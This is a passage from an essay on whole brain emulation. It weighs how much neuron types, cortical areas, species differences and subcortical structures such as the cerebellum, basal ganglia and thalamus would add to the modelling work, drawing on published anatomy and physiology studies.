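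Modelling neurons in more detail requires more computing and a much more demanding scan. Simulating a millisecond of activity takes about 5 operations for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which just sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. It takes about 1,200 for a single-compartment model that tracks ion channels, and a thousand to ten thousand times more than that if the model divides the neuron's branches into compartments. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected emulation to need a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and a model that includes each cell's chemistry. Two thought it might at first have to include the states and positions of protein complexes.

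### From worm to human

Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones also show that they don't treat the human brain as many copies of a fly's brain. They place a partial emulation, such as one of a retina, a cluster of invertebrate neurons or a circuit from the visual cortex, before the emulation of any whole animal. The partial emulation is based on a scan of one individual, and each later milestone tests something new.

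| Milestone | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Worm, or another animal with a fixed set of neurons | Whether scanning, interpretation and simulation work together on a complete animal |
| Snail or insect | Whether the model behaves appropriately and learns, and whether it keeps what the animal learned before the scan |
| Mouse or rat | Whether the method can handle the anatomy of a mammal's brain |
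| Larger mammal | How well individuality, memories and skills survive, and whether the procedure is safe |
| Human | Whether people can interact with the emulation |

The mouse is listed separately because success with an insect would leave mammalian anatomy untested. A pipeline that had run only on insects would include few of the rules for mammalian neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom say that once an automated pipeline exists, the main issue will be scaling up techniques that have worked on a small scale. That would be true if the pipeline already included those rules.

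Koene asked in the interview whether anything besides scale separates a fly emulation from a human one, though he was mainly wondering how success with flies would affect funding. The milestones suggest that the physical handling, imaging and tracing could carry over with improvements, but that the models of cells and synapses would carry over only where mammals use the same parts.

### What a scan must supply for one mammalian neuron

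Layer 5 pyramidal cells show what that involves. They sit in the fifth of the cortex's six layers, receive signals through branches called dendrites that often reach almost to the surface, and carry the cortex's output to distant parts of the brain and spinal cord. Worms, flies and fish have no neocortex, so they lack these cells. The table below, which draws mostly on Sandberg and Bostrom's discussion of scanning, lists what a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell would need.

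| Quantity | What electron microscope images show | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and thickness of each branch | Nearly all of it | – |
| Position and partner of each synapse | Nearly all of it | – |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | Usually, from the thickness of its membranes | Labels for transmitters |
| Strength of each synapse | Part of it, from size and shape | Labels for receptors, or recordings |
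| Types and density of ion channels along each branch | Nothing directly | Labels for proteins, gene activity, or recordings |
| How synapses weaken or strengthen during rapid use | Nothing directly | Recordings from pairs of living cells |
| Rule for lasting change in synapses | Nothing directly | Experiments on living tissue, lasting minutes to hours |
| Response to neuromodulators | Nothing directly | Labels for receptors, plus experiments |

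A simple calculation shows why a cell's shape isn't enough. In a branch that conducts passively, a voltage *V*₀ falls with distance *x* as *V*(*x*) = *V*₀*e*^(−*x*/λ). The length constant λ is √((*d*/4)(*R*ₘ/*R*ₐ)), where *d* is the branch's diameter, *R*ₘ the resistance of its membrane and *R*ₐ the resistance along its interior. Images show *d* but neither resistance. Suppose *R*ₘ is uncertain by a factor of four, so that λ could be 2 or 4 millimetres, both within the range that Sandberg and Bostrom call typical. A signal from a synapse 1 millimetre away would reach the cell body at 61% or 78% of its original strength. With thousands of synapses, errors of that size could easily change when the cell fires.

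It is unclear whether modellers can infer the missing values from a cell's appearance. For layer 5 pyramidal cells, some studies have found a link between shape and firing pattern and others have not. Many synapses are "silent" (they lack one common type of receptor and stay inactive until something switches them on) but look the same as working ones in electron micrographs. One database of cortical neurons that the roadmap describes stores 420 measurements per cell, of which 234 concern geometry and 186 concern electrical responses and gene activity.

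Better scans would fill some of these gaps. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, and attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), which discusses one plan to use this method for human emulation, says the plan is most likely to fail at labelling enough membrane proteins, which include the receptors and ion channels in the table. Even with a complete protein map, researchers would still need experiments to establish what a given mixture of proteins does.

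### How many kinds of part

Some of these quantities, such as a cell's shape, partners and synaptic strengths, differ from cell to cell, so a project has to scan them in every cell. Others, such as a learning rule or the behaviour of a channel, may be the same throughout a cell type, so researchers could establish them once, in living tissue from other animals or from surgery, and reuse them. The work of building an emulation is then roughly *Ka* + *Nb*, where *K* is the number of kinds of part that nobody has yet modelled, *a* the research each kind takes, *N* the number of neurons and *b* the work of scanning and tracing each neuron.

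People who treat scale as the main variable are focusing on *Nb*, which can reasonably be estimated by multiplication. The objection from specialisation is about *Ka*. From a fly to a human, *N* grows 600,000-fold, but *K* may grow very little. One estimate in the roadmap allows for up to 10,000 human neuron types, and the male fly already has more than that by the criterion used to classify its neurons. But most of the human types will be new, so the work on flies won't have covered them.

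The essay *8 Examples Informing My Pessimism on Uploading Without Reverse Engineering* (2023) makes the strongest case that *Ka* is large. It suggests that emulators may picture the brain arranging a small set of components into a wide variety of circuits, which would make the components much easier to characterise than the circuits are to understand. That advantage disappears if there are about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. One of its examples is the synaptic triad in the thalamus, where three neurons meet at a junction instead of the usual two, and one of them sends its output through a dendrite, which normally receives input.

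Another example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin. While a mother nurses, they fire together in a burst every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of hormone makes the breast release milk. Researchers took decades to reproduce these bursts from the properties of the individual cells, although the cells are unusually easy to study and researchers knew what the model had to do. The successful model, from 2008, has dendrites that release both oxytocin and a second kind of signal. Some of the communication travels through the surrounding fluid instead of across synapses, so a connectome would not have shown it.

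The example also gives emulators some support, because the model did eventually work. The essay's version of the genome argument also applies to both sides. It argues that a brain can have no more than a few thousand kinds of functional circuit, because there are only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The kinds of component come from the same genes, so their number is similarly limited, though only loosely because genes act in combination. Solving a few thousand problems as hard as the oxytocin cells would take an enormous research programme, though perhaps not an impossible one with enough automation.

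Koene's answer is to treat each part as a black box, recording the signals that go in and out and fitting a function that turns one into the other. Ted Berger's group took this approach in its work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. The method would spare modellers much of the biochemistry, but they would need recordings from living tissue for every kind of part, and in mammals the deep structures are the hardest to record in detail. A reader of the 2023 essay proposed going further and training an artificial network to match everything a living mouse senses and does. That could avoid the problem of cell types altogether, but it would produce a simulation of the mouse, not an emulation.

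### Different levels of detail, and some understanding

Several of the possible complications that Sandberg and Bostrom list matter more in some regions than in others. Direct electrical contacts between neurons seem relatively rare in mammals but occur in the retina and in parts of the brainstem. Electric fields from active neurons may affect neighbouring neurons in the olfactory system, but insulation and fluid prevent this in most other regions. Adult brains grow new neurons in only a few places. Signals that diffuse through the fluid between cells spread at different rates in different regions. Sandberg and Bostrom rate diffusing signals as "somewhat likely" to be necessary and field effects as "possible", and expect either to be moderately difficult to add.

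Koene's hunch is that an emulation will use one level of detail for most of the brain and "dive deeper" in some places or at some times. That seems a sensible way to handle specialisation, but somebody has to decide where and when more detail is needed. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), raises a related question about the roadmap's phrase "all relevant properties". He argues that a belief may be defined by what it does, so that a copy of the right causal links would have the same belief, but that this is less plausible for an experience such as seeing green. Which details are relevant would then depend on the correct theory of consciousness. His worry would apply equally to a uniform brain. Specialisation adds a practical difficulty, since even someone who cares only about behaviour may need different details in different regions.

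Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Modellers need theories to recognise which data matter, and some knowledge of what a region does to check their model of it. The 2023 essay gives another example of what they could easily miss. An animal that eats a new food and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid the taste. In the insular cortex, a new taste starts two chemical processes within about half an hour. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight, and they probably keep the neurons ready to link the food with the sickness. A team that tested those neurons for a few seconds at a time would find their behaviour confusing, and if it had never heard of taste aversion, it would have little reason to test them again hours later.

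## Whether the cortex repeats one circuit

The taste neurons in the insular cortex may have their own learning rules, or may be ordinary cortical neurons that receive unusual signals. The same uncertainty applies to every other area of the cortex, and one widely used map divides each human hemisphere into 180 areas. If those areas share a circuit, researchers building an emulation can study one or two closely and reuse most of the results. Otherwise, they could have to solve hundreds of separate research problems for the cortex alone.

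Cortical uniformity can mean that the areas of a single brain share a circuit or that mouse, monkey and human cortex share one, and either claim could be true without the other. If the circuit is shared only across areas, researchers could work out its rules from the small pieces of temporal and frontal cortex that surgeons remove from patients, then apply them to the whole human cortex. If it is shared only across species, they could study each area in mice and apply the results to the matching human area, where there is one. If neither claim is true, they would need experiments on living tissue from human areas that surgeons almost never operate on.

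### Counting neurons from surface to white matter

The best-known evidence for uniformity is a set of neuron counts from six cortical areas in each of five species. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, cut thin sections at right angles to the brain's surface and counted every neuron in a strip running from the surface down to the white matter. Each strip was 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick, so it covered 750 square micrometres of surface.

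| Species | Average neurons per strip, five non-visual areas | Average neurons per strip, primary visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 105–112 | 112 |
| Rat | 104–108 | 108 |
| Cat | 104–114 | 110 |
| Macaque | 109–115 | 268 |
| Human | 102–108 | 259 |

The areas differ a good deal in thickness and the brains differ enormously in size, yet the number of neurons under a patch of surface of a given size hardly changes. The exception is the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes), which in primates has about two and a half times as many. Rockel and colleagues inferred that evolution had enlarged the cortex by adding surface, without changing the number of neurons under each patch.

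A count of 110 neurons per 750-square-micrometre strip equals about 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre. But the tissue had shrunk during preparation, by 18% in each direction according to a test on one human brain. The strip therefore covered about 750/0.82² = 1,115 square micrometres of living cortex, which lowers the density to about 99,000 neurons per square millimetre.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues later found otherwise in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (2008). They dissolved tissue and counted nuclei from nine primate species and a tree shrew, and found that the number of neurons per unit of cortical surface area varied threefold. *The elephant brain in numbers* reports a much wider range, with averages of 10,752 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex in elephants, 80,064 in humans and 122,998 in squirrel monkeys. The elephant's large cortex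 therefore did not evolve simply by adding more of the same columns.

To look for variation within single brains, Christine Collins and colleagues removed and flattened the cortex of several primates, cut it into pieces and counted the neurons in each piece (*Neuron densities vary across and within cortical areas in primates*, 2010). Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay reanalysed the data in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* (2012). They found that neuron density and the number of neurons under each unit of surface each varied about fivefold, while thickness varied about twofold. The extra neurons in posterior cortex are packed more tightly, so measuring thickness alone misses most of the difference.

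Neuron density also rises from the front and side of the cortex towards the back and middle. Cahalane and colleagues fitted a curve to this trend. In baboons, position along that one axis accounted for 81% of the variation in density between 141 samples. Primary sensory areas were 1.26 times as dense as the curve predicted for a non-sensory area in the same place. The trend probably arises in the embryo, because the back of the cortex goes on producing neurons for longer than the front, by as much as three weeks for some regions in macaques.

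For *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013) cut one hemisphere from a 65-year-old woman into 101 sections. They found around 20,000 neurons under each square millimetre at the frontal pole, up to 70,000 at the occipital pole, at the back of the head, and more than 90,000 in V1. The prefrontal cortex had 10% of the grey matter (the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies) but only 7.6% of the neurons, while the occipital region had 23% of the grey matter and a third of the neurons.

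Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the volume of grey matter against the number of neurons in each section of the cortex. The points formed two lines, one for the occipital cortex and one for everything else, including the prefrontal cortex. They would have formed one line if all areas followed the same rule, and scattered if each area followed its own. By this measure, the human cortex has two kinds of tissue, which is much closer to a single kind than to a different kind for each of 180 areas.

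### Why the counts disagree

Cahalane and colleagues thought the data from Collins's group "surely provides closure on this matter". The next year, Nikoosh Carlo and Charles Stevens repeated the 1980 experiment in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (2013). They used stereology, a set of modern sampling methods for estimating the number of objects in a volume from thin sections, and got the same result as Rockel and colleagues.

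The disagreement probably has more to do with where researchers sample than with how they count. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* reports that stereology and two versions of the dissolving method gave matching results for the same well-defined area, chimpanzee V1. Rockel and colleagues studied six sites per brain, only one of them well forward in the frontal lobe, and Carlo and Stevens followed their design. Repeating that design can show that the original counts were accurate at those sites, but it can't reveal a gradient between them.

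The ramp is also fairly flat at the front and steep at the back, so several non-visual sites could give similar counts while V1, at the top, gave a much higher one. In the human hemisphere, neuron density stayed level through the front 40 slices and then climbed. This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because the number of neurons under each square millimetre still rose from front to back when Ribeiro and colleagues left out the occipital region, while Rockel and colleagues saw no such trend between their frontal, motor and parietal sites.

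Comparisons within one study are more reliable than absolute numbers, because an error that affects every sample equally doesn't change the ratios between areas. Corrected for shrinkage, Rockel and colleagues' 1980 figures for human cortex come to about 93,000 neurons per square millimetre outside V1 and 232,000 inside it. Dividing the total count for Ribeiro's hemisphere by its surface area gives an average of only 49,000, partly because tissue stuck to the blade during slicing. Rockel and colleagues' first human V1 counts were also too low, because many small cells had not taken up the stain, and they had to restain the slides and count again.

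The variation occurs in mice as well as primates. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a review of about a hundred papers, lists estimates from 48,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the orbital cortex, at the front, to 155,000 in the visual cortex. Some of that spread comes from differences between laboratories. But *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* compares regions using one method and finds that a region's surface area accounts for only about 54% of the variation in its number of neurons. If every square millimetre held the same number, the figure would be close to 100%.

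*Ubiquitous lognormal distribution of neuron densities in mammalian cerebral cortex* combines neuron density measurements from mice, humans and five other primates. In each species, the densities of different areas follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Multiplicative processes, such as repeated cell division at slightly different rates in different places, tend to produce this pattern. It therefore fits a single growth process running for different lengths of time across the cortical sheet better than it fits a separate design for each area.

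The number of neurons per column probably isn't constant as a general law, but this matters less for emulation than the long argument over it might suggest. Two columns with 110 neurons each could have quite different wiring, and columns with 50 and 150 neurons could follow the same wiring rule. The counts show how much cortex there is to scan in each area. Finding out whether areas need different models requires studying the types of neurons they contain and what those neurons do.

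### Giving an area somebody else's input

If all cortex runs the same circuit, auditory cortex should be able to process visual input. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in ferrets, which are born so early in brain development that surgeons can still redirect the fibres growing from the eye. The surgeons remove the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus, and fibres from the retina grow in to replace it. Visual signals then follow the usual route from the thalamus to the auditory cortex.

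Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined auditory cortex that had been rewired to receive visual input. In normal V1, neighbouring cells respond to edges at similar angles, and these groups of cells form an orderly map. The rewired auditory cortex developed similar groups, though their map was less orderly. Its cells were about as selective for angle as those in V1, and the long sideways connections between them resembled those of V1 more than those of normal auditory cortex.

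A companion experiment examined the animals' behaviour for evidence of what they experienced. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, rewired one hemisphere of each ferret and trained the animal to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal hemisphere could see them. The researchers then showed lights in the part of the visual field that reached the brain only through the rewired pathway, and the ferrets went to the spout for light. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart with this pathway, but they needed coarser stripes than normal ferrets do.

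This is good evidence that two primary sensory areas share many mechanisms, including rules for learning from input. The untidy map and poorer acuity might mean that auditory cortex differs from visual cortex in ways that input can't remove, or that the rerouted fibres carried a poorer signal.

Early blindness is a natural version of the experiment. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported in 1996 that V1 became active when people blind from an early age read Braille. The following year, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted this activity with magnetic pulses over the back of the head, and blind readers made more mistakes. The same pulses did not impair sighted people's sense of touch, so the visual cortex was apparently helping the blind readers read.

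Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten classic studies of this kind, including those on ferrets and blind people, in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They object to the idea that a brain region takes on a new function unrelated to its old one, though they don't dispute that people recover abilities or adapt to losing a sense. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), they think the brain is "utilising latent capacities that have been present since birth".

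Part of their case concerns how researchers map the brain, which is usually by labelling each patch of cortex with the input that drives it hardest. A patch labelled "index finger" may also respond weakly to the middle finger. If the index finger is lost, the middle finger becomes the strongest remaining input and the patch is relabelled, so the map appears to change greatly even though the weaker connection was already there. Makin's group tested this by numbing a finger with an injection, and found that the patch labelled as that finger's still carried information about the others.

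In a 2008 study, Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded sighted adults for five days, and the participants' visual cortex began to respond to touch. The effect disappeared within a day of removing the blindfold. New long-distance fibres can't grow and vanish that fast, so the touch signals must already have had a route to the visual cortex.

Makin and Krakauer go further and deny that the cortex is ever "pluripotent", even early in development. Their argument refutes only the version of cortical uniformity in which each area starts blank and could become anything. If auditory cortex has a latent capacity to detect the angle of an edge, which ferrets never needed for hearing, that capacity may come with the standard cortical circuit, more or less as Mountcastle proposed. Alternatively, the area's old and new functions may overlap. In people blind from early life, for instance, an area that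 normally handles visual motion can respond to moving sounds, which suggests that it keeps its specialty and changes only its source of information.

Both answers may be right in different places. The experiments on rewired ferrets seem to support the first, at least for primary sensory areas, because the angle of an edge has no obvious counterpart in sound. Nobody has done an equivalent experiment in which, for example, the prefrontal cortex receives the input that normally goes to V1. The ferrets' rewiring also began around birth, so the results are weak evidence about whether an adult's areas are still alike after decades of different use.

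### The same types in different amounts

Douglas and Martin (2004) argued from anatomy that all neocortical areas share a common circuit. In their proposed circuit, signals from the thalamus provide only a small fraction of the excitation. Local pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) amplify the signal by exciting one another, inhibitory neurons restrain the activity, and cells in the deep layers send the result elsewhere. They suggested that the layers act as a scaffold that limits which neurons can meet and connect, so that one growth plan could produce much the same wiring everywhere.

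Researchers can now compare the cell types in different cortical areas by extracting the nuclei of individual cells, reading which genes are active in each, and grouping the cells that match. Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues did this for eight areas of human cortex in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023) and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all eight. The proportions of the excitatory classes varied substantially. V1 again stood out, with many more excitatory cells in its fourth layer, some specialised inhibitory neurons and an unusual ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells.

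The cortex looks less uniform when its cells are divided into finer types. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted nearly 24,000 cells from two distant parts of the mouse cortex, V1 and a motor area near the front, into 133 types. The two areas shared almost all the types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one of them. Since most cortical neurons are excitatory, that result on its own would count against reusing a model of one area for another.

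In a larger survey in 2021, Zizhen Yao and colleagues profiled about 1.3 million cells from the whole mouse cortex and hippocampus and found gradual changes in gene activity across the cortical sheet. Two samples from opposite ends of a gradient look like two types, while samples from the middle show the intermediate stages. The same problem arises in the dispute over neuron counts. Cahalane and colleagues compare the cortex to a staircase, which has real steps and also an overall slope, and the comparison fits both cases.

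Cells of the same class can differ greatly in size. Guy Elston injected dye into pyramidal cells in the third layer of monkey cortex and counted the spines on the branches around the cell body. Spines are small bumps on a dendrite, and most carry an excitatory synapse. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that he found the smallest and simplest branches in V1, with the lowest density of spines, and that all three measures increase through the later visual areas. Elston found up to sixteen times as many spines per cell in the prefrontal cortex as in V1.

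The sixteenfold difference applies to one class of neuron, in one layer and on one part of the dendrite, so it overstates the contrast between whole areas. A cruder estimate covers all neurons. Cahalane and colleagues cite evidence that adult visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex have roughly the same number of synapses per cubic millimetre. Ribeiro's V1 samples had about 58,000 neurons per milligram and the prefrontal samples about 18,000. If each milligram has the same number of synapses, the average prefrontal neuron has about 3.3 times as many as the average V1 neuron.

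Pyramidal cells also develop differently from area to area, so their sizes diverge as an animal grows up. In macaques, those in V1 may lose as much as 30% of their dendritic tree between birth and adulthood, while those in the primary auditory cortex grow until about seven months of age and then start to shrink.

Some of these differences matter much more for emulation than others. A scan would record the size of a particular cell's branches and the position of nearly every spine, so the model would include the sixteenfold difference even if nobody could explain it. But size can change how a neuron works, because signals fade along a branch and distant branches can process their inputs separately. A simplified model that fits a compact V1 cell may therefore fail for a large prefrontal one, even if both have identical channels.

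In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), Mountcastle allowed that modules may vary in cell type, number, connections and mode of processing between large divisions of the brain. He claimed a basic similarity of design only within each division, which is much weaker than the idea of one cortical algorithm that people often attribute to him.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The MICrONS project mapped the block of mouse cortex with 523 million synapses, which spans V1 and three neighbouring visual areas. Before the team killed the mouse and imaged the tissue, they recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while it watched videos. The results, published together in April 2025, let researchers compare what neurons in more than one area respond to with what they connect to.

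Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the data to test whether excitatory neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, as earlier work had found within V1. The pattern held across layers and between areas, including in connections from later areas back to V1. It remained after they accounted for neurons having more chances to connect when their branches pass close together. What a neuron responds to predicted its partners, but the position in the visual field it responds to did not improve the prediction beyond proximity.

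Another team, led by Marissa Weis, used software to describe the shapes of more than 30,000 excitatory neurons in the block. The team found that most of the cells lay along a continuum, with a few exceptions in layers 5 and 6, whereas anatomists have traditionally sorted such cells into distinct types by eye. The clearest difference between areas was in layer 4, where V1 had more neurons without the usual tuft of branches near the surface.

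Inhibitory neurons connected more selectively. Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues traced all of them in a column with 1,352 neurons and found that many mainly targeted particular kinds of excitatory cell, even where several kinds were mixed together. A rule that connected neighbouring cells at random would miss this pattern, so a modeller needs to know the cell types to predict which cells inhibit which.

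These findings support a shared plan with modest local changes, but they come from four neighbouring visual areas in a single mouse. Mapping a similar block of mouse motor or prefrontal cortex could show whether the rules hold across areas that have very different functions.

### From mouse to human

The second claim, that different mammals share a cortical circuit, also gets its best support from comparisons of cell types. In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex* (2019), Rebecca Hodge and colleagues sorted cells from the human temporal cortex into 75 types and matched most of them to mouse cell types. However, the matched cells often differed in number, position, shape and gene activity. Genes for serotonin receptors were among those that differed most. A model of the human cortex based on mouse responses to serotonin might therefore react wrongly to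 this neuromodulator, which affects mood and arousal.

In *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022), Sahil Loomba and colleagues compared wiring directly, using electron microscopy on samples from mice, macaques and humans. The inhibitory share of neurons was about two and a half times as large in humans as in mice. Human pyramidal cells nevertheless didn't receive much more inhibition, because the additional inhibitory neurons mostly connected to one another, forming a much larger inhibitory network than in mice.

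Nobody could have predicted that network by multiplying a mouse circuit. But Loomba and colleagues found it with electron microscopy, so an electron microscopy scan of a human brain would include it. Differences that don't show up in such images are a bigger problem for emulation.

In *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics* (2021), Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded from layer 5 pyramidal cells in ten species, from shrews to humans. These are the large output neurons whose modelling requirements are listed in the previous section's table. Larger neurons have less membrane for their volume. In nine of the species, larger cells made up for this with more ion channel activity per area of membrane, which kept the total for a given volume of brain about the same. A modeller could therefore estimate the strength of two important kinds of channel from a cell's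 size.

Human neurons did not follow the rule that held across the nine other species, because their channel activity was far lower than their size predicted. Marmosets and macaques did follow it, so channel activity can't be extrapolated even from monkeys to humans, although neuron counts make that step look smooth. The human samples came from patients who needed brain surgery, usually for epilepsy, so they may not be typical. Even so, anyone who used the nine-species rule to set the channels of an emulated human cell would risk getting its electrical behaviour badly wrong.

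Human dendrites may also have abilities that rodent dendrites lack. Pyramidal cells in the second and third layers of human temporal cortex have about three times the total branch length of their mouse counterparts. Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from the branches of such cells in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), and found a kind of electrical pulse that researchers had not seen in rodents. The pulse was strongest when the input just reached the threshold and weakened as the input increased.

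Most models of neurons assume that more input produces at least as much output. With a pulse that weakens as input increases, a single branch of a neuron could respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. People had thought this calculation, called "exclusive or", required a network of several neurons. It is unknown whether living human brains use the pulse this way. But a model fitted only to mouse neurons would probably leave it out, however many neurons the model had.

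### How large the variation is

The cortex seems to follow one plan that evolution and development adjust from region to region, mostly by degrees. The size of these adjustments depends a lot on what one measures.

| Property | Between areas of one cortex | Between species |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons under each square millimetre | 3- to 5-fold in primates | 11-fold from elephant to squirrel monkey |
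| Synapses per neuron | about 3-fold in humans on average; up to 16-fold for spines on some monkey cells | larger dendrites in humans than in mice |
| Broad cell classes | the same 24 in eight human areas | most mouse and human types match |
| Share of inhibitory neurons | varies, with V1 the most unusual | 2.5 times as high in humans as in mice |
| Ion channels in layer 5 output cells | few direct comparisons | follows cell size in nine species, but not in humans |

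Graded variation would greatly reduce the number of models to build. If each of the 24 broad classes needed a new model in each of 180 areas, the total would be 4,320. If one model per class worked everywhere after an adjustment for position, the total would be 24, plus the measurements needed to set the adjustments. The gradients in density and gene activity favour the smaller number. V1 probably needs extra work, and so may parts of the frontal cortex, where excitatory cells differ most from those at the back. A total in the low hundreds seems more likely than one in the thousands, though 24 is almost certainly too few because the broad classes contain many finer types.

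That guess assumes that learning rules vary about as smoothly as the cells do, and hardly anyone has checked. Most experiments on lasting changes in synapses use the hippocampus or the sensory cortex of rodents. Marcus and colleagues hypothesised that cells that look identical carry different tags and learn differently because of them, and that question is still open. Measuring gene activity could reveal the tags, but recordings from living tissue would be needed to find out what they do.

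The mouse is still useful for finding which cell classes exist and how they tend to connect, provided that researchers then measure the channels, receptors and dendritic pulses again in human cells. Surgeons can supply human tissue from the temporal lobe and parts of the frontal lobe, but very rarely from V1, which differs most from the rest of the cortex by nearly every measure above.

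## How the cerebellum and subcortical structures differ

Even if a few hundred cell models were enough to model the cortex, an emulator would still need the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons, and the structures beneath the cortex, which have fewer than one billion. The cerebellum repeats one small circuit millions of times, while the hypothalamus and brainstem consist of many small clusters of neurons with separate functions, often with cell types found nowhere else.

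### One circuit, 69 billion neurons

Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are among the smallest in the brain. A granule cell typically has four short dendrites. Each receives input from one mossy fibre, which carries signals from the body, the brainstem or the cortex (via the pons in the brainstem). The granule cell's axon rises towards the surface of the cerebellum, where it splits in a T shape to form a "parallel fibre" a few millimetres long.

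Parallel fibres pass through the flat, fan-shaped dendrites of Purkinje cells. A single Purkinje cell receives signals from 100,000 or more of these fibres. In an adult, it usually also receives one climbing fibre, which starts in a brainstem nucleus called the inferior olive and winds around the dendrites, making hundreds of contacts. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. They inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, which send signals to the rest of the brain.

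David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the circuit learns from errors. In a simplified version, a Purkinje cell's activity is *P* = Σ*w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the activity of granule cell *i* and *w*ᵢ is the strength of its synapse. When a movement goes wrong, the climbing fibre delivers an error signal *e*, and each strength changes by Δ*w*ᵢ = −η*g*ᵢ*e*, where η sets the speed of learning. Only the synapses that were active around the time of the error weaken. (Marr had expected them to strengthen, but Masao Ito's experiments in the 1980s supported Albus.)

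If a rabbit repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye, some Purkinje cells start to pause their firing shortly before the puff. The pause releases neurons in the deep nuclei from inhibition, and these trigger a well-timed blink. Later work has found that learning also changes several other synapses in the circuit, so an emulator would need more than one learning rule, though the list still looks fairly short.

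The human cerebellum has about 15 million Purkinje cells with 100,000 inputs each, for a total of 1.5 trillion connections. Granule cells receive fewer than 300 billion more. Cerebellar neurons therefore average about 26 inputs each, compared with thousands for a cortical pyramidal cell.

The cerebellum is the best case for the scale view. *In the Light of Evolution* reports that the numbers of cerebellar and cortical neurons seem to increase together across mammals, at a fairly steady ratio of about four to one. Most of the extra neurons in a larger mammalian brain are therefore granule cells, and a good granule cell model would cover more of a human brain's neurons than all the cortical models combined. Stripes of Purkinje cells differ in gene activity and resting firing rate, but these are variations on a familiar cell. Modelling most of the brain's neurons would not necessarily capture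 most of what it does, though, since a few people are born without a cerebellum and still learn to walk and talk.

### Loops through the basal ganglia and thalamus

According to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026), the human basal ganglia have roughly 200 million neurons. That is about one in every 430 neurons in the brain. Here too, most of the neurons are of one type. Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* that medium spiny neurons make up about three-quarters of the total in primates. These cells are in the striatum, the input stage, where they receive signals from the cortex and thalamus. They inhibit the cells they contact.

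The output stage of the basal ganglia fires almost constantly and inhibits the thalamus and parts of the brainstem. Medium spiny neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor inhibit the output stage directly. When they fire, the thalamus and brainstem are released from inhibition and an action can go ahead. Medium spiny neurons with the D2 receptor inhibit an intermediate nucleus that would otherwise quieten the output stage, so their firing increases the inhibition of the thalamus and brainstem. The thalamus passes the result back to the cortex, which completes the loop. Several such loops run in parallel, some for movement and others for motivation.

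Learning in these loops depends on dopamine from the midbrain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that their firing resembled a quantity from reinforcement learning theory, δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*). Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the reward the animal expected from its previous situation, *V*(*s*′) is what it expects from the new one, and γ discounts future reward. δ is positive when things go better than expected. On the standard account, the dopamine released then strengthens the inputs that had just activated D1 cells and weakens those onto D2 cells, which makes the same action more likely next time. Dopamine neurons also respond to movement and novelty, so the equation probably describes only part of their activity.

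A few hundred thousand dopamine neurons supply the whole human striatum. People who lose most of them develop the slowness and rigidity of Parkinson's disease, even though nearly all the striatum's medium spiny neurons survive.

The relay cells of the thalamus, which pass signals on to the cortex, have a calcium channel that stops working at ordinary resting voltages and recovers only after about a tenth of a second of stronger inhibition. In an alert animal, chemical signals from the brainstem keep the cells slightly excited, so the channel stays inactive and the cells fire roughly in proportion to their input. In deep sleep those signals fade, the channel recovers, and the same input sets off a short burst of spikes followed by a pause. A simple leaky integrate-and-fire model can't switch between these two firing modes.

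Synapse counts would also be misleading in the thalamus. Only about a tenth of the synapses on a visual relay cell there come from the eye, yet they largely determine what the cell responds to. Modellers can't simply enlarge a mouse thalamus either, because primates have local inhibitory neurons throughout the thalamus, while mice have hardly any outside its visual part.

### Eight hundred hunger neurons

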